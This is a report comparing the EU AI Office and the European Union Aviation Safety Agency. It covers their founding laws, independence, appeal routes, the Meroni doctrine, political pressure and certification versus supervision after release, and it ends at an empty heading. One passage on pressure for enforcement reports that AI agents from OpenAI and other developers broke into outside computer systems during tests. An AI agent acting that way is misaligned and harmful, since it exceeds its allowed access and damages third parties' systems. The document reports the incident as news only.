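# The EU AI Office and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Compared as Technical Regulators

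## The two regulators and the laws behind them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), based in Cologne, certifies civil aircraft designs before the aircraft fly and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. It is separate from the European Commission and has operated since 2003. The European AI Office, based in Brussels, supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind a chatbot. It is part of the Commission, which set it up in 2024, and its powers to enforce the rules on these models date only from August 2026.

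### How EU safety law divides the work

Most EU safety law starts with a regulation. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council (national government ministers) adopt it together. A regulation binds directly in every Member State, as EASA explains in *What is the 'Basic Regulation'?*, so national parliaments don't have to pass it into law first.

Regulations on technical subjects leave much of the detail for the Commission to fill in later. It can adopt delegated acts, which supplement a regulation or change its non-essential parts. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting before a deadline, which is three months under the EU's AI law. The Commission can also adopt implementing acts, which make sure that everyone applies the regulation in the same way. A committee of national representatives checks these acts.

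The EU legislature has often created decentralised agencies, such as EASA, for subjects that need a permanent technical staff. These agencies are outside the Commission and have their own management boards and budgets. They also have legal personality, which means they can make contracts, employ people and go to court in their own name.

National authorities do much of the everyday work. They handle applications, inspect companies and penalise those that break the rules. How much of this work an EU body does itself differs from field to field.

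### EASA and the Basic Regulation

The EU founded EASA by a regulation of 2002, and the agency started work in 2003. A new regulation replaced the founding one in 2008. The current law is Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, known in aviation as the Basic Regulation. It aims for a high and uniform level of civil aviation safety and of environmental protection, according to the European Parliament's *Common rules in the field of civil aviation* (2018).

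The consolidated *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EASA, 2023) has a whole chapter on EASA's tasks. The agency certifies the designs of aircraft, engines, propellers and parts (type certification) and issues mandatory safety information about designs already in service. It approves design organisations, as well as manufacturers, maintenance firms and pilot schools with their main place of business outside the EU. It also certifies air navigation companies that serve the whole of Europe and authorises foreign airlines to fly commercially into the EU. It writes opinions that the Commission uses to prepare binding rules, and it issues technical specifications. It must react without delay to urgent safety problems, inspect how the Member States apply the law, and publish a safety review every year.

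That leaves much to national aviation authorities. An airport gets its certificate from the authority of the country where it is located. Unless the Basic Regulation assigns a task to someone else, the responsible authority is that of the country where the applicant has its principal place of business or, failing that, lives or is established. National authorities therefore issue airlines' operating certificates and pilots' licences, and approve most factories and workshops inside the EU. A Spanish airline that flies Airbus A350s, for example, relies on EASA's certificate for the aircraft's design and on the Spanish authority's certificate for its own operations.

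A Member State can ask EASA to take over its responsibilities, and a company that operates in several Member States can also request this transfer.

### The AI Office and the AI Act

The European Commission created the AI Office without a vote in Parliament or the Council, through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision placed the Office in a Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), and took effect on 21 February 2024.

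At that point, the law the Office was to apply did not yet exist. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, and the Commission wanted preparations to begin before formal adoption. The law followed in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. References to the AI Office in the Act legally mean the Commission.

The AI Act has two main parts. The larger part covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, and sorts them by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most other systems face light duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the components that developers build systems from. This chapter is the AI Office's main responsibility.

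The decision of January 2024 tasked the Office with developing tests for the capabilities of these models, watching for unforeseen risks, investigating possible infringements and preparing the Commission's decisions. It also tasked the Office with supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe and the competitiveness of the EU economy, which has no counterpart in type certification. The organisation chart reflects both sets of tasks. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has six units, including "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety". The other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

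### Models, providers and the 10^25 presumption

*Article 3* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can serve as a component in many different products. The definition applies regardless of how the company sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

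The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this includes companies established outside the EU, and that offering a model as a download, through a cloud service or through an interface for other software can count as placing it on the market. A model that a company uses only internally can also count as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

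All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, chiefly to document the model and to inform the developers who build on it. Providers of a "model with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

Systemic risk has a long definition. In short, it is a risk that:

- comes from "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
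- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
- can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

Because the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, the standard rises as the technology improves. Capabilities are also hard to measure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in its current wording, therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computer chips perform. A thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to perform that many.

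A provider can estimate this figure before training ends, so the deadline for notifying the Commission can start during training. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, according to *Art. 52 AI Act*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the text.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a provider whose model passes the threshold may contest the classification by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, the group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The number of operations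 is therefore a rough trigger for scrutiny, since it measures the effort that went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act as hardware and algorithms improve, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed that schedule. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's general application date.

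The main reason for the change was that the technical standards companies were meant to follow for high-risk systems were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on its own later decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council both rejected that idea and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

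| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
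| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed fields such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems the longest. It also gave providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated. Each Member State got until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new AI systems. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, so the AI Office's core powers took effect on schedule, while much of the national side of the AI Act had not yet begun.

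Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI safety components in aviation. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which also amends the Basic Regulation, extends that duty to further rules on aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. It leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge, so the AI Office will not check AI systems in cockpits.

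### What national authorities keep

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, are responsible for AI systems unless the AI Act assigns supervision of a system to the AI Office.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date, the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission had proposed to cover only cases where a single provider developed both the model and the system, and the Council added corporate groups. The second consists of AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

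National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group: those related to regulated products, those for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

This can split responsibility for one piece of software between the AI Office and a national authority. If a company offers a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. An employer that uses either product is a "deployer" under the Act, and it answers to a national authority unless it belongs to the provider's group.

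The law provides some links between the national and EU levels. A national authority that has good reason to suspect an infringement involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Before the Office restricts a system or takes it off a national market, it must notify that country's authority.

### The two bodies side by side

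| | EASA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Regulation of 2002; now the Basic Regulation of 2018 | Commission Decision of 24 January 2024; tasks under the AI Act |
| Location | Cologne | Brussels, within DG CONNECT |
| Legal form | Decentralised agency with legal personality | Part of the Commission, without legal personality |
| What it regulates | Aircraft, engine and propeller designs; design organisations; certain non-EU companies | General-purpose AI models; AI systems from the same provider or group, with exceptions; AI in very large platforms and search engines |
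| Main instrument | Type certificate, before a design enters service | Supervision of models without prior approval |

On paper, EASA looks like the stronger regulator because it is a separate legal entity and can refuse to issue a certificate. The AI Office is part of the Commission and acts with its authority, and the Commission can write secondary law and impose penalties itself.

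## Legal personality and independence

EASA has legal personality, so it can make contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name. The AI Office has no legal personality, so the Commission does these things for it.

Independence is distinct from legal personality. A regulator is independent to the extent that it can decide a case on its merits without anyone else dictating the result. That depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, who may give it instructions, who controls its money and staff, and who can overturn its decisions.

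Legal personality can support independence, because a separate body has its own budget and staff, but it guarantees very little. A company wholly owned by a ministry is a legal person but may still take daily orders from the minister. Conversely, the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is part of the Commission and has no legal personality, but EU law forbids its director-general to take instructions about its investigations from any government or EU institution, including the Commission.

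### How EASA is governed

The consolidated Basic Regulation makes EASA a "body of the Union" with legal personality. In each Member State, EASA has the widest legal capacity that national law gives to any legal person. Its Executive Director represents it. EASA must pay compensation for damage that it or its staff cause in their work, and the Court of Justice decides disputes over that compensation.

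The European Union's *Basic Regulation 216/2008* (2008), which the current law replaced, explains why the EU chose a separate agency. The EU wanted a single specialised expert body that was "independent in relation to technical matters" and had legal, administrative and financial autonomy. The agency's independence was limited to those matters, and it had to fit into the existing "balance of powers" between the EU institutions, and both limits still shape what EASA can do.

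A Management Board oversees EASA. It has 29 voting members, one appointed by each of the 27 Member States and two by the Commission, who serve renewable four-year terms. Members must have overall responsibility at least for civil aviation safety policy in their own country, so the Board consists largely of senior national aviation officials. A separate advisory body of interested parties sends four observers, who cannot vote.

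Most decisions of EASA's Management Board need a simple majority. The annual budget, the work programme and any decision to appoint or remove the Executive Director or extend their term need a two-thirds majority, or 20 of the 29 votes. Budget and staffing decisions, including disciplinary action against the Executive Director, also need a positive vote from the Commission, so it can veto them even though it has only two votes.

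The Commission draws up the list of candidates for EASA's Executive Director after an open selection procedure. The Management Board chooses from that list, and the chosen candidate answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament before taking office. The term is five years, and the Board can extend it once, by up to five more, if the Commission proposes it.

EASA's executive director can be removed only if the Commission proposes it and the Board approves by a two-thirds vote. National governments can't start the procedure. A director who refuses to certify a politically important aircraft is therefore fairly safe until the end of the term. A director who wants a second term is less protected, because an extension requires the goodwill of both the Commission and the Board.

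Article 104 states that EASA's Executive Director "shall neither seek nor take instructions from any government or from any other body". This applies without prejudice to the powers of the Commission and the Management Board, so both keep their ordinary controls. But the Board cannot grant or refuse a certificate. It sets the general procedure for individual decisions and may advise the director. The Executive Director approves certificates or delegates that to EASA staff, and no minister or commissioner is above them in the approval chain.

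EASA must also account for its work to Parliament and the Commission. The Executive Director reports to Parliament on request, and each year Parliament decides whether to grant "discharge", its formal approval of how the director spent the budget. The Commission evaluates EASA every five years. If it finds the agency is no longer justified, it can propose to change or repeal the Basic Regulation, but Parliament and the Council would have to approve the proposal.

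### The AI Office as a "function" of the Commission

By contrast, Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI systems, general-purpose AI models and AI governance. This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

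Article 3(47) makes every reference to the Office a reference to the Commission, so it makes no legal difference which one an article names. Article 92, for example, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model and the Commission to demand access to it. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) states that the Office issues no binding decisions of its own and only supports the Commission. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since added articles under which the "AI Office" adopts decisions and imposes fines concerning AI systems. These are also Commission decisions, because Article 3(47) still applies.

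| | EASA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs a binding decision? | The Executive Director, or staff with delegated powers | The Commission, or a commissioner or senior official acting for it |
| Who employs the staff? | EASA | The Commission |
| Who answers to Parliament? | The Executive Director | The Commission as a whole; in practice, the commissioner in charge |
| Who is the defendant in court? | EASA | The Commission |

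The same EU staff rules cover ordinary employees of both bodies, but the positions of their heads differ. The head of the AI Office is a Commission official who works under the director-general of DG CONNECT, who in turn works under a commissioner. The AI Act gives the head no fixed term or special protection against removal, and it does not bar superiors from giving the head instructions.

Novelli and colleagues add that DG CONNECT's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. They found nothing in the AI Act or the January 2024 decision about the Office's composition or how much autonomy it has. The Act requires the Commission to entrust enforcement of the rules on AI models to the Office and to give it adequate resources, but leaves the Commission free to organise its own departments. The Commission could move the Office to another department or change its internal structure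 without asking Parliament or the Council.

The AI Act contains no guarantee of independence for the AI Office similar to those it gives other bodies. National authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and members of the scientific panel may not take instructions from anyone when they advise the Office.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) offers a weak basis for arguing that the Office has a legal duty of independence. Its preamble describes the Office as having "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority" for the AI systems it supervises, and a company could argue that the duty comes with the role. However, the duty in Article 70 applies to national authorities, a preamble creates no obligations by itself, and the passage doesn't cover general-purpose models. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles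 everyone to impartial treatment by EU institutions, which protects a company against bias but doesn't stop a commissioner from telling officials which cases to pursue.

The EU treaties protect the Commission's independence by barring commissioners from taking instructions from any government. Each Member State has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, but the board only advises. The AI Office must consult the board before evaluating a model and inform it of fines. The board cannot appoint or dismiss anyone at the Office or set the Office's budget. National governments therefore have less formal power over the AI Office than over EASA.

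### When EASA refuses a certificate

If EASA's engineers conclude that a manufacturer's design doesn't meet the requirements for a type certificate, EASA must hear the manufacturer before refusing the application. Its decision must give reasons and explain how to appeal.

The applicant then has two months to appeal in writing to EASA's Board of Appeal. Others can also appeal if the decision concerns them directly and individually. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Executive Director suspends it. If the Executive Director considers the appeal well founded, EASA must correct its decision within two months.

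Otherwise the Board of Appeal examines the case. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/446* (2026), the Board consists of two technical experts and a lawyer, who chairs it. The experts need substantial professional experience in certification, oversight, enforcement or the environmental performance of flights, in disciplines such as aircraft structures, avionics or rotor systems. The Board can call in up to two more members for a difficult case. It decides by majority, with a casting vote for the chair, and members may not abstain.

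EASA describes the Board of Appeal as part of its administrative structure but independent in its findings. The Management Board appoints the Board of Appeal's members from a list that the Commission draws up. They may not do any other work for the agency or take instructions. Only the Commission can remove them during their term, and it must have serious grounds and hear the Management Board's opinion first.

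If the Board of Appeal agrees with the applicant, it can't issue the certificate itself. It sends the case back to EASA, which must make a new decision that takes the Board's findings into account. If the Board rejects the appeal, the applicant can sue EASA in the EU's General Court. Applicants must go to the Board before the General Court, but Member States and EU institutions can go to the court directly. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is possible on points of law, but that court must first agree to hear it, because two bodies have already examined the case.

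EASA lists only eight Board of Appeal decisions between December 2012 and April 2025. The case numbers run up to 23, which suggests that most appeals end without a published decision. One appeal that went on to the EU courts came from Heli-Flight, a German company that wanted EASA to approve the conditions for flying a Robinson R66 helicopter. The Board ruled against it in December 2012, and the courts dismissed its challenges in 2014 and 2016.

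### When the Commission fines a model provider

Officials of the AI Office start a case against a model provider. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If the officials suspect an infringement, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

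The AI Office has no board of appeal. A provider can sue the Commission directly in the General Court, within the two months allowed by the EU treaties, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The courts have more power over the amount of the fine than over a certification decision. They have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. But if a court annuls EASA's refusal of a certificate, its engineers have to decide again.

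The Commission's technical findings about AI models get less specialist scrutiny than EASA's findings about aircraft. A helicopter manufacturer gets a hearing before experts in rotor systems, but AI developers have no equivalent. If the Commission concluded that a provider had failed to reduce a serious cyberattack risk in its model, and the provider objected that the tests were badly designed, judges without a technical background would be the first people outside the Commission to rule on the dispute. EU courts usually give authorities some discretion on complex technical assessments and look for clear errors.

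The Commission's reasoning can also be hard to see. Novelli and colleagues warn that the Office's support to the Commission is opaque, which could hide the reasons for delegated and implementing acts and make those acts harder to challenge. They want the Office's contributions documented and disclosed. The Digital Omnibus on AI partly addresses this for AI systems by letting companies under investigation see the Office's file, though not its internal documents, and by requiring the Office to publish its decisions. For general-purpose models, the AI Act leaves the detailed safeguards to implementing acts.

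Wealthy companies may use the courts to delay regulation. Novelli and colleagues expected some providers to contest the classification of their models as posing systemic risk, partly to postpone the stricter duties. However, a Commission decision stays in force during legal action unless the provider persuades a judge to suspend it.

### The Meroni doctrine

The main legal limit on EU agencies comes from *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left the running of a scrap metal scheme to two private-law bodies, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, objected to payments under the scheme. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making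 economic policy, because that would shift responsibility to bodies outside the treaties and upset the balance of powers between the institutions. The Court applied the same reasoning to a modern agency in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting on falling prices) in an emergency. The Court upheld that power because the legislation set precise conditions for using it.

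Type certification fits within this limit. EASA's engineers use considerable judgement, but they apply it to requirements that exist before the decision, and a court can check the decision against them. EASA's emergency powers are also limited. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, it can order corrective action only from people and companies for whom it is the competent authority. It can issue safety bulletins with non-binding recommendations to others in aviation. EASA also drafts rules, but the Commission adopts them.

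The AI Act calls for much wider judgements. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Suppose a model used by millions of people gives some of them real help with cyberattacks. Whether to recall it depends on how likely the harm is, how well safeguards might work, and how much a recall would harm the hospitals and companies that rely on the model. No technical standard determines how to weigh these factors. The legislature could not easily give an agency such an open power, but it can give one to the Commission, which is politically responsible for its decisions under the treaties.

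The same is true of the power to change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which the treaties allow the legislature to give only to the Commission. An agency could draft the change but not adopt it.

The Meroni doctrine, which limits the powers the EU can delegate to its agencies, is looser than it was in 1958. After the 2014 short-selling judgment, the EU could probably let an agency test models, classify them against fixed criteria and order specific corrections. To let an agency order recalls, the EU would have to define the grounds for them far more tightly than the AI Act does.

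### DG CONNECT's double role

People who want a separate regulator often point out that the AI Office promotes the same technology it regulates. The European Commission lists several growth programmes among the Office's work. The AI Continent action plan of April 2025 is meant to turn European research and industry into "AI accelerators". The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 aims to get more companies, especially small ones, to use AI. GenAI4EU supports new applications in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector.

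This creates a conflict of interest for the Office's managers. If they restrict a widely used model, European companies that adopted it with the Commission's encouragement will lose a tool, and the managers' own adoption programmes will suffer. The managers could also be too strict with foreign companies. Most of the leading models come from American companies, and a department that wants Europe to have its own AI industry might be harder on them than on a European developer such as Mistral.

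There is no public evidence that either has happened. The Office's powers over models are only four months old, so there are few decisions to judge it by. The double role also has a practical benefit, since officials who work with developers every day learn how the technology is built and used.

The US Federal Aviation Administration also had a legal duty to promote the industry it regulated, until Congress removed that duty in 1996 after a fatal ValuJet crash. EASA still faces some tension between promotion and regulation, because the Basic Regulation names the competitiveness of the EU's aviation industry among its objectives. But EASA has no programme comparable to the AI Office's work on adoption.

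### Pressure from Washington and from companies

The US government openly disagrees with the EU about regulating AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules and promised to keep enforcing the EU's own (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A month earlier, she had argued that the US was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws, at a summit where Washington argued the opposite (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). These disagreements are about policy and don't show that the US has tried to influence a particular case.

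The Commission is nevertheless exposed to trade pressure because, unlike EASA's Executive Director, it also runs EU trade policy. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) covered a new round of the US-EU trade dispute in August, in which Washington accused Brussels of helping China to evade tariffs. That round wasn't about AI, but the commissioners who have to manage such disputes would also decide on a large fine for an American AI company.

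The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act shows that it can act against powerful American companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this record as the closest precedent for the AI Office. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year, but fined X €120 million in December 2025. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with the law, from entering the country.

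European companies have lobbied too. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The late technical standards were a genuine reason for the delay, and it applied only to the rules for high-risk systems, so the companies got only part of what they wanted.

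Since August 2026, the Commission has also faced pressure to do more. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and other developers broke into outside computer systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first real test of the law, and Uuk reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

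These appeals rest on the assumption that political leaders can speed up or slow down enforcement, which is reasonable because the AI Office is inside the Commission. The Commission's spokesman also gave the public warning about recalls, so politicians and the regulator communicate through the same channel.

### Pressure on EASA

EASA faces pressure from the governments represented on its Management Board. The agency inspects how national aviation authorities apply EU law, and senior officials from those same countries sit on the Board and vote on its budget and the director's contract. France, Germany and Spain also own shares in Airbus, so three of these governments have a financial interest in a major applicant.

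They can influence a certificate only indirectly. They have three of the Board's 29 votes, and the Board doesn't vote on certificates. A government that wanted a quick approval would have to apply pressure through the budget, the agency's priorities or the director's hopes of a second term.

The aviation industry pays EASA fees for certification, which raises the suspicion that the agency treats applicants as customers. Two features of the system reduce that risk. The Commission sets the fees by implementing act, so EASA can't bargain over them with a manufacturer. And a manufacturer that dislikes EASA's demands can't apply to a rival authority for the same EU certificate.

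EASA isn't fully separate from the Commission either. The Commission proposes EASA's directors, can veto its budget and adopts its rules. Novelli and colleagues cite research that found most EU agencies keep close ties with the Commission department they regard as their "parent".

A separate agency is therefore more independent in making individual technical decisions. EASA's independence in these decisions comes mainly from the director's fixed term, the difficult removal procedure and the ban on instructions, and less from legal personality itself. The AI Office is probably better protected than EASA against pressure from national governments. However, it is vulnerable to pressure from the rest of the Commission, because the law does not protect its officials if a commissioner wants a case dropped for reasons of trade or industrial policy.

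### The case for political control

Many people would see that last point as an advantage. A decision to recall a major AI model could disrupt work across Europe, and there is a good argument that politicians should make it and answer for it. Parliament has to approve the Commission before it takes office, can question commissioners, and can force the whole Commission to resign. It can invite EASA's director to explain the agency's work and can refuse to approve the agency's accounts, but it can't remove the director.

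Political control also suits a field in which people disagree about the goal. Almost everyone agrees that an airliner should not crash, so governments can leave most of the remaining questions to engineers. There is no similar agreement on which AI risks matter most or how much usefulness to give up to reduce them, and an unelected technical director would have little authority to settle these questions for 27 countries.

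The argument has two weaknesses. First, Parliament can only dismiss the Commission as a whole, which it is very unlikely to do over one AI case. Second, political responsibility is a reason for commissioners to decide how to respond to a risk, but not to influence factual findings about whether the risk exists, such as whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

The AI Act separates these two steps to some extent by letting the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model. But the Commission chooses the experts and decides whether to use them. The EU could strengthen the separation without creating a new agency, for example by giving the AI Office's technical staff the same protection from instructions that OLAF's director-general has.

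By 2 August 2028, the Commission must assess whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, it must report on the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency. *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* (Pavlidis, 2025) supports creating such an agency. The Commission must take the views of Parliament and the Council into account, but it will be reviewing an office that is legally part of the Commission.

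## Approval before use and supervision after release

EASA must approve the design of a new airliner before any airline can carry passengers in it. A company can release a new AI model in the EU without anyone's approval, and the AI Office can object to the model only after people have started using it.

### Certification, conformity assessment and supervision

In certification, a public authority examines a product and issues a document that allows its use. The manufacturer must first apply and show that the product meets the requirements. If the evidence is inconclusive, the authority withholds the certificate and the manufacturer bears the cost of the delay.

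Conformity assessment is the usual method in EU law for goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices, and the AI Act uses it for high-risk AI systems. The amended text from Osborne Clarke defines it as the process of demonstrating whether such a system fulfils the Act's requirements. The provider starts the process and often does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on its product. Some products need a notified body, which is a designated independent testing organisation. A provider that assesses its own product decides whether the evidence is good enough, although an authority can check later.

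Under supervision after release, a company has to obey the rules from the first day, but it can sell its product without first proving that it complies. An authority that suspects a problem has to gather evidence and establish an infringement before it can impose a fine, and the product normally stays in use in the meantime.

| | Who must act first | While the evidence is unclear | Who bears the cost of doubt |
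|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The manufacturer | The product stays out of service | The manufacturer |
| Conformity assessment | The manufacturer, alone or with a notified body | The assessor decides whether the product is ready | The manufacturer if the assessor is strict, users if not |
| Supervision | The authority | The product stays in use | Users and the public |

If engineers disagree about whether a new type of aircraft battery could catch fire, the manufacturer has to satisfy EASA that the battery meets the requirements before the aircraft can enter service. EASA doesn't have to prove that the battery will catch fire. If experts disagree about whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider can decide whether to put the model on sale before the disagreement is resolved.

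### From application to type certificate

The rules for approving aircraft designs are in Part 21, an annex to Regulation (EU) No 748/2012. EASA's *Certification Process for TC, RTC, STC, Changes, Repairs, ETSO Authorizations* (2025), a work instruction for its staff, divides each project into five phases, numbered 0 to IV.

Phase 0 starts with the application. EASA checks that the manufacturer is eligible and can carry out the project, and a project certification manager takes charge. The manufacturer presents the aircraft to EASA's managers, who put together a team of specialists. If the manufacturer is new to the process, EASA explains each side's rights and duties and how the two sides will settle disagreements.

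In Phase I, the manufacturer takes the specialists through the design in detail. It has to point out anything new, any unconventional use, and any feature that experience has shown could become unsafe. EASA then establishes the certification basis, the set of requirements that this design must meet. EASA starts from the latest safety and environmental requirements in force on the application date, according to its *Aircraft certification*.

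Those general requirements don't fit every design. EASA can add special conditions for novel features. Airbus's A321XLR, for example, has a large fuel tank built into the rear fuselage, so EASA wrote a special condition on protecting the passengers above it from a fire outside the aircraft. EASA can also relax a requirement. Its *21.B.70 Certification specifications* explains that if a design can't meet the intent of a specification, the agency may accept mitigating factors, provided the design still achieves the safety objective.

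In Phase II, the manufacturer writes a certification programme, which matches each requirement with a method of proving compliance, such as a calculation, a simulation or a flight test. For a large aircraft, the programme usually fills several documents. EASA has to accept the programme, and the certification basis becomes final when it does. EASA can still reopen the certification basis before approval if the manufacturer changes the design, if tests reveal a weakness, or if similar aircraft in service turn out to have an unsafe feature.

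In Phase III, the longest, the manufacturer carries out the analyses and tests, including ground tests of how the structure withstands bird strikes and years of fatigue. EASA's specialists check a sample of this work by reading reports, watching tests, auditing the manufacturer and taking part in test flights.

The prototype has no certificate yet, so even these flights require a permit to fly. A national authority issues the permit once EASA or, in some cases, an approved company has approved the flight conditions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* extended the permit requirement to certain check flights after maintenance, because such flights had led to accidents.

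When the tests are complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of compliance, stating that it has shown compliance with the whole certification basis and found no feature that could make the aircraft unsafe for its intended use. The declaration also covers the parts of the design that EASA never examined.

Phase IV is the final phase and overlaps with the testing. For a large aircraft, it starts about six months before the target date. In its instruction, EASA warns that problems often appear late and tells staff to keep the manufacturer's deadlines in mind but stay focused on safety. The project manager can keep a list of open items, each with a proposed safeguard, such as a limit in the flight manual, and a plan for resolving it after certification. EASA can therefore issue a type certificate while some questions remain open, but it knows what they are and has accepted the interim safeguards.

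The type certificate covers the design, its operating limits and the certification basis. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness from a national authority. Some supporting material can come after the type certificate. For example, the manufacturer can finish demonstrating its data on pilot training later, as long as it does so before anyone has to use the data.

EASA stays involved after an aircraft enters service, a stage called "continuing airworthiness". EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains this stage using an invented manufacturer, Superflying, which must report any occurrence that could lead to an unsafe condition and propose a way to restore the level of safety. EASA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes a correction compulsory for every aircraft of that type.

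A manufacturer of large aircraft has five years to complete the project under the agreed certification basis. EASA can extend the period, but the manufacturer may then have to meet newer requirements. Airbus launched the A350 programme in December 2006, flew the first aircraft in June 2013 and received EASA's type certificate in September 2014. Development took nearly eight years, including about 15 months of flight testing.

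### How EASA decides what to check

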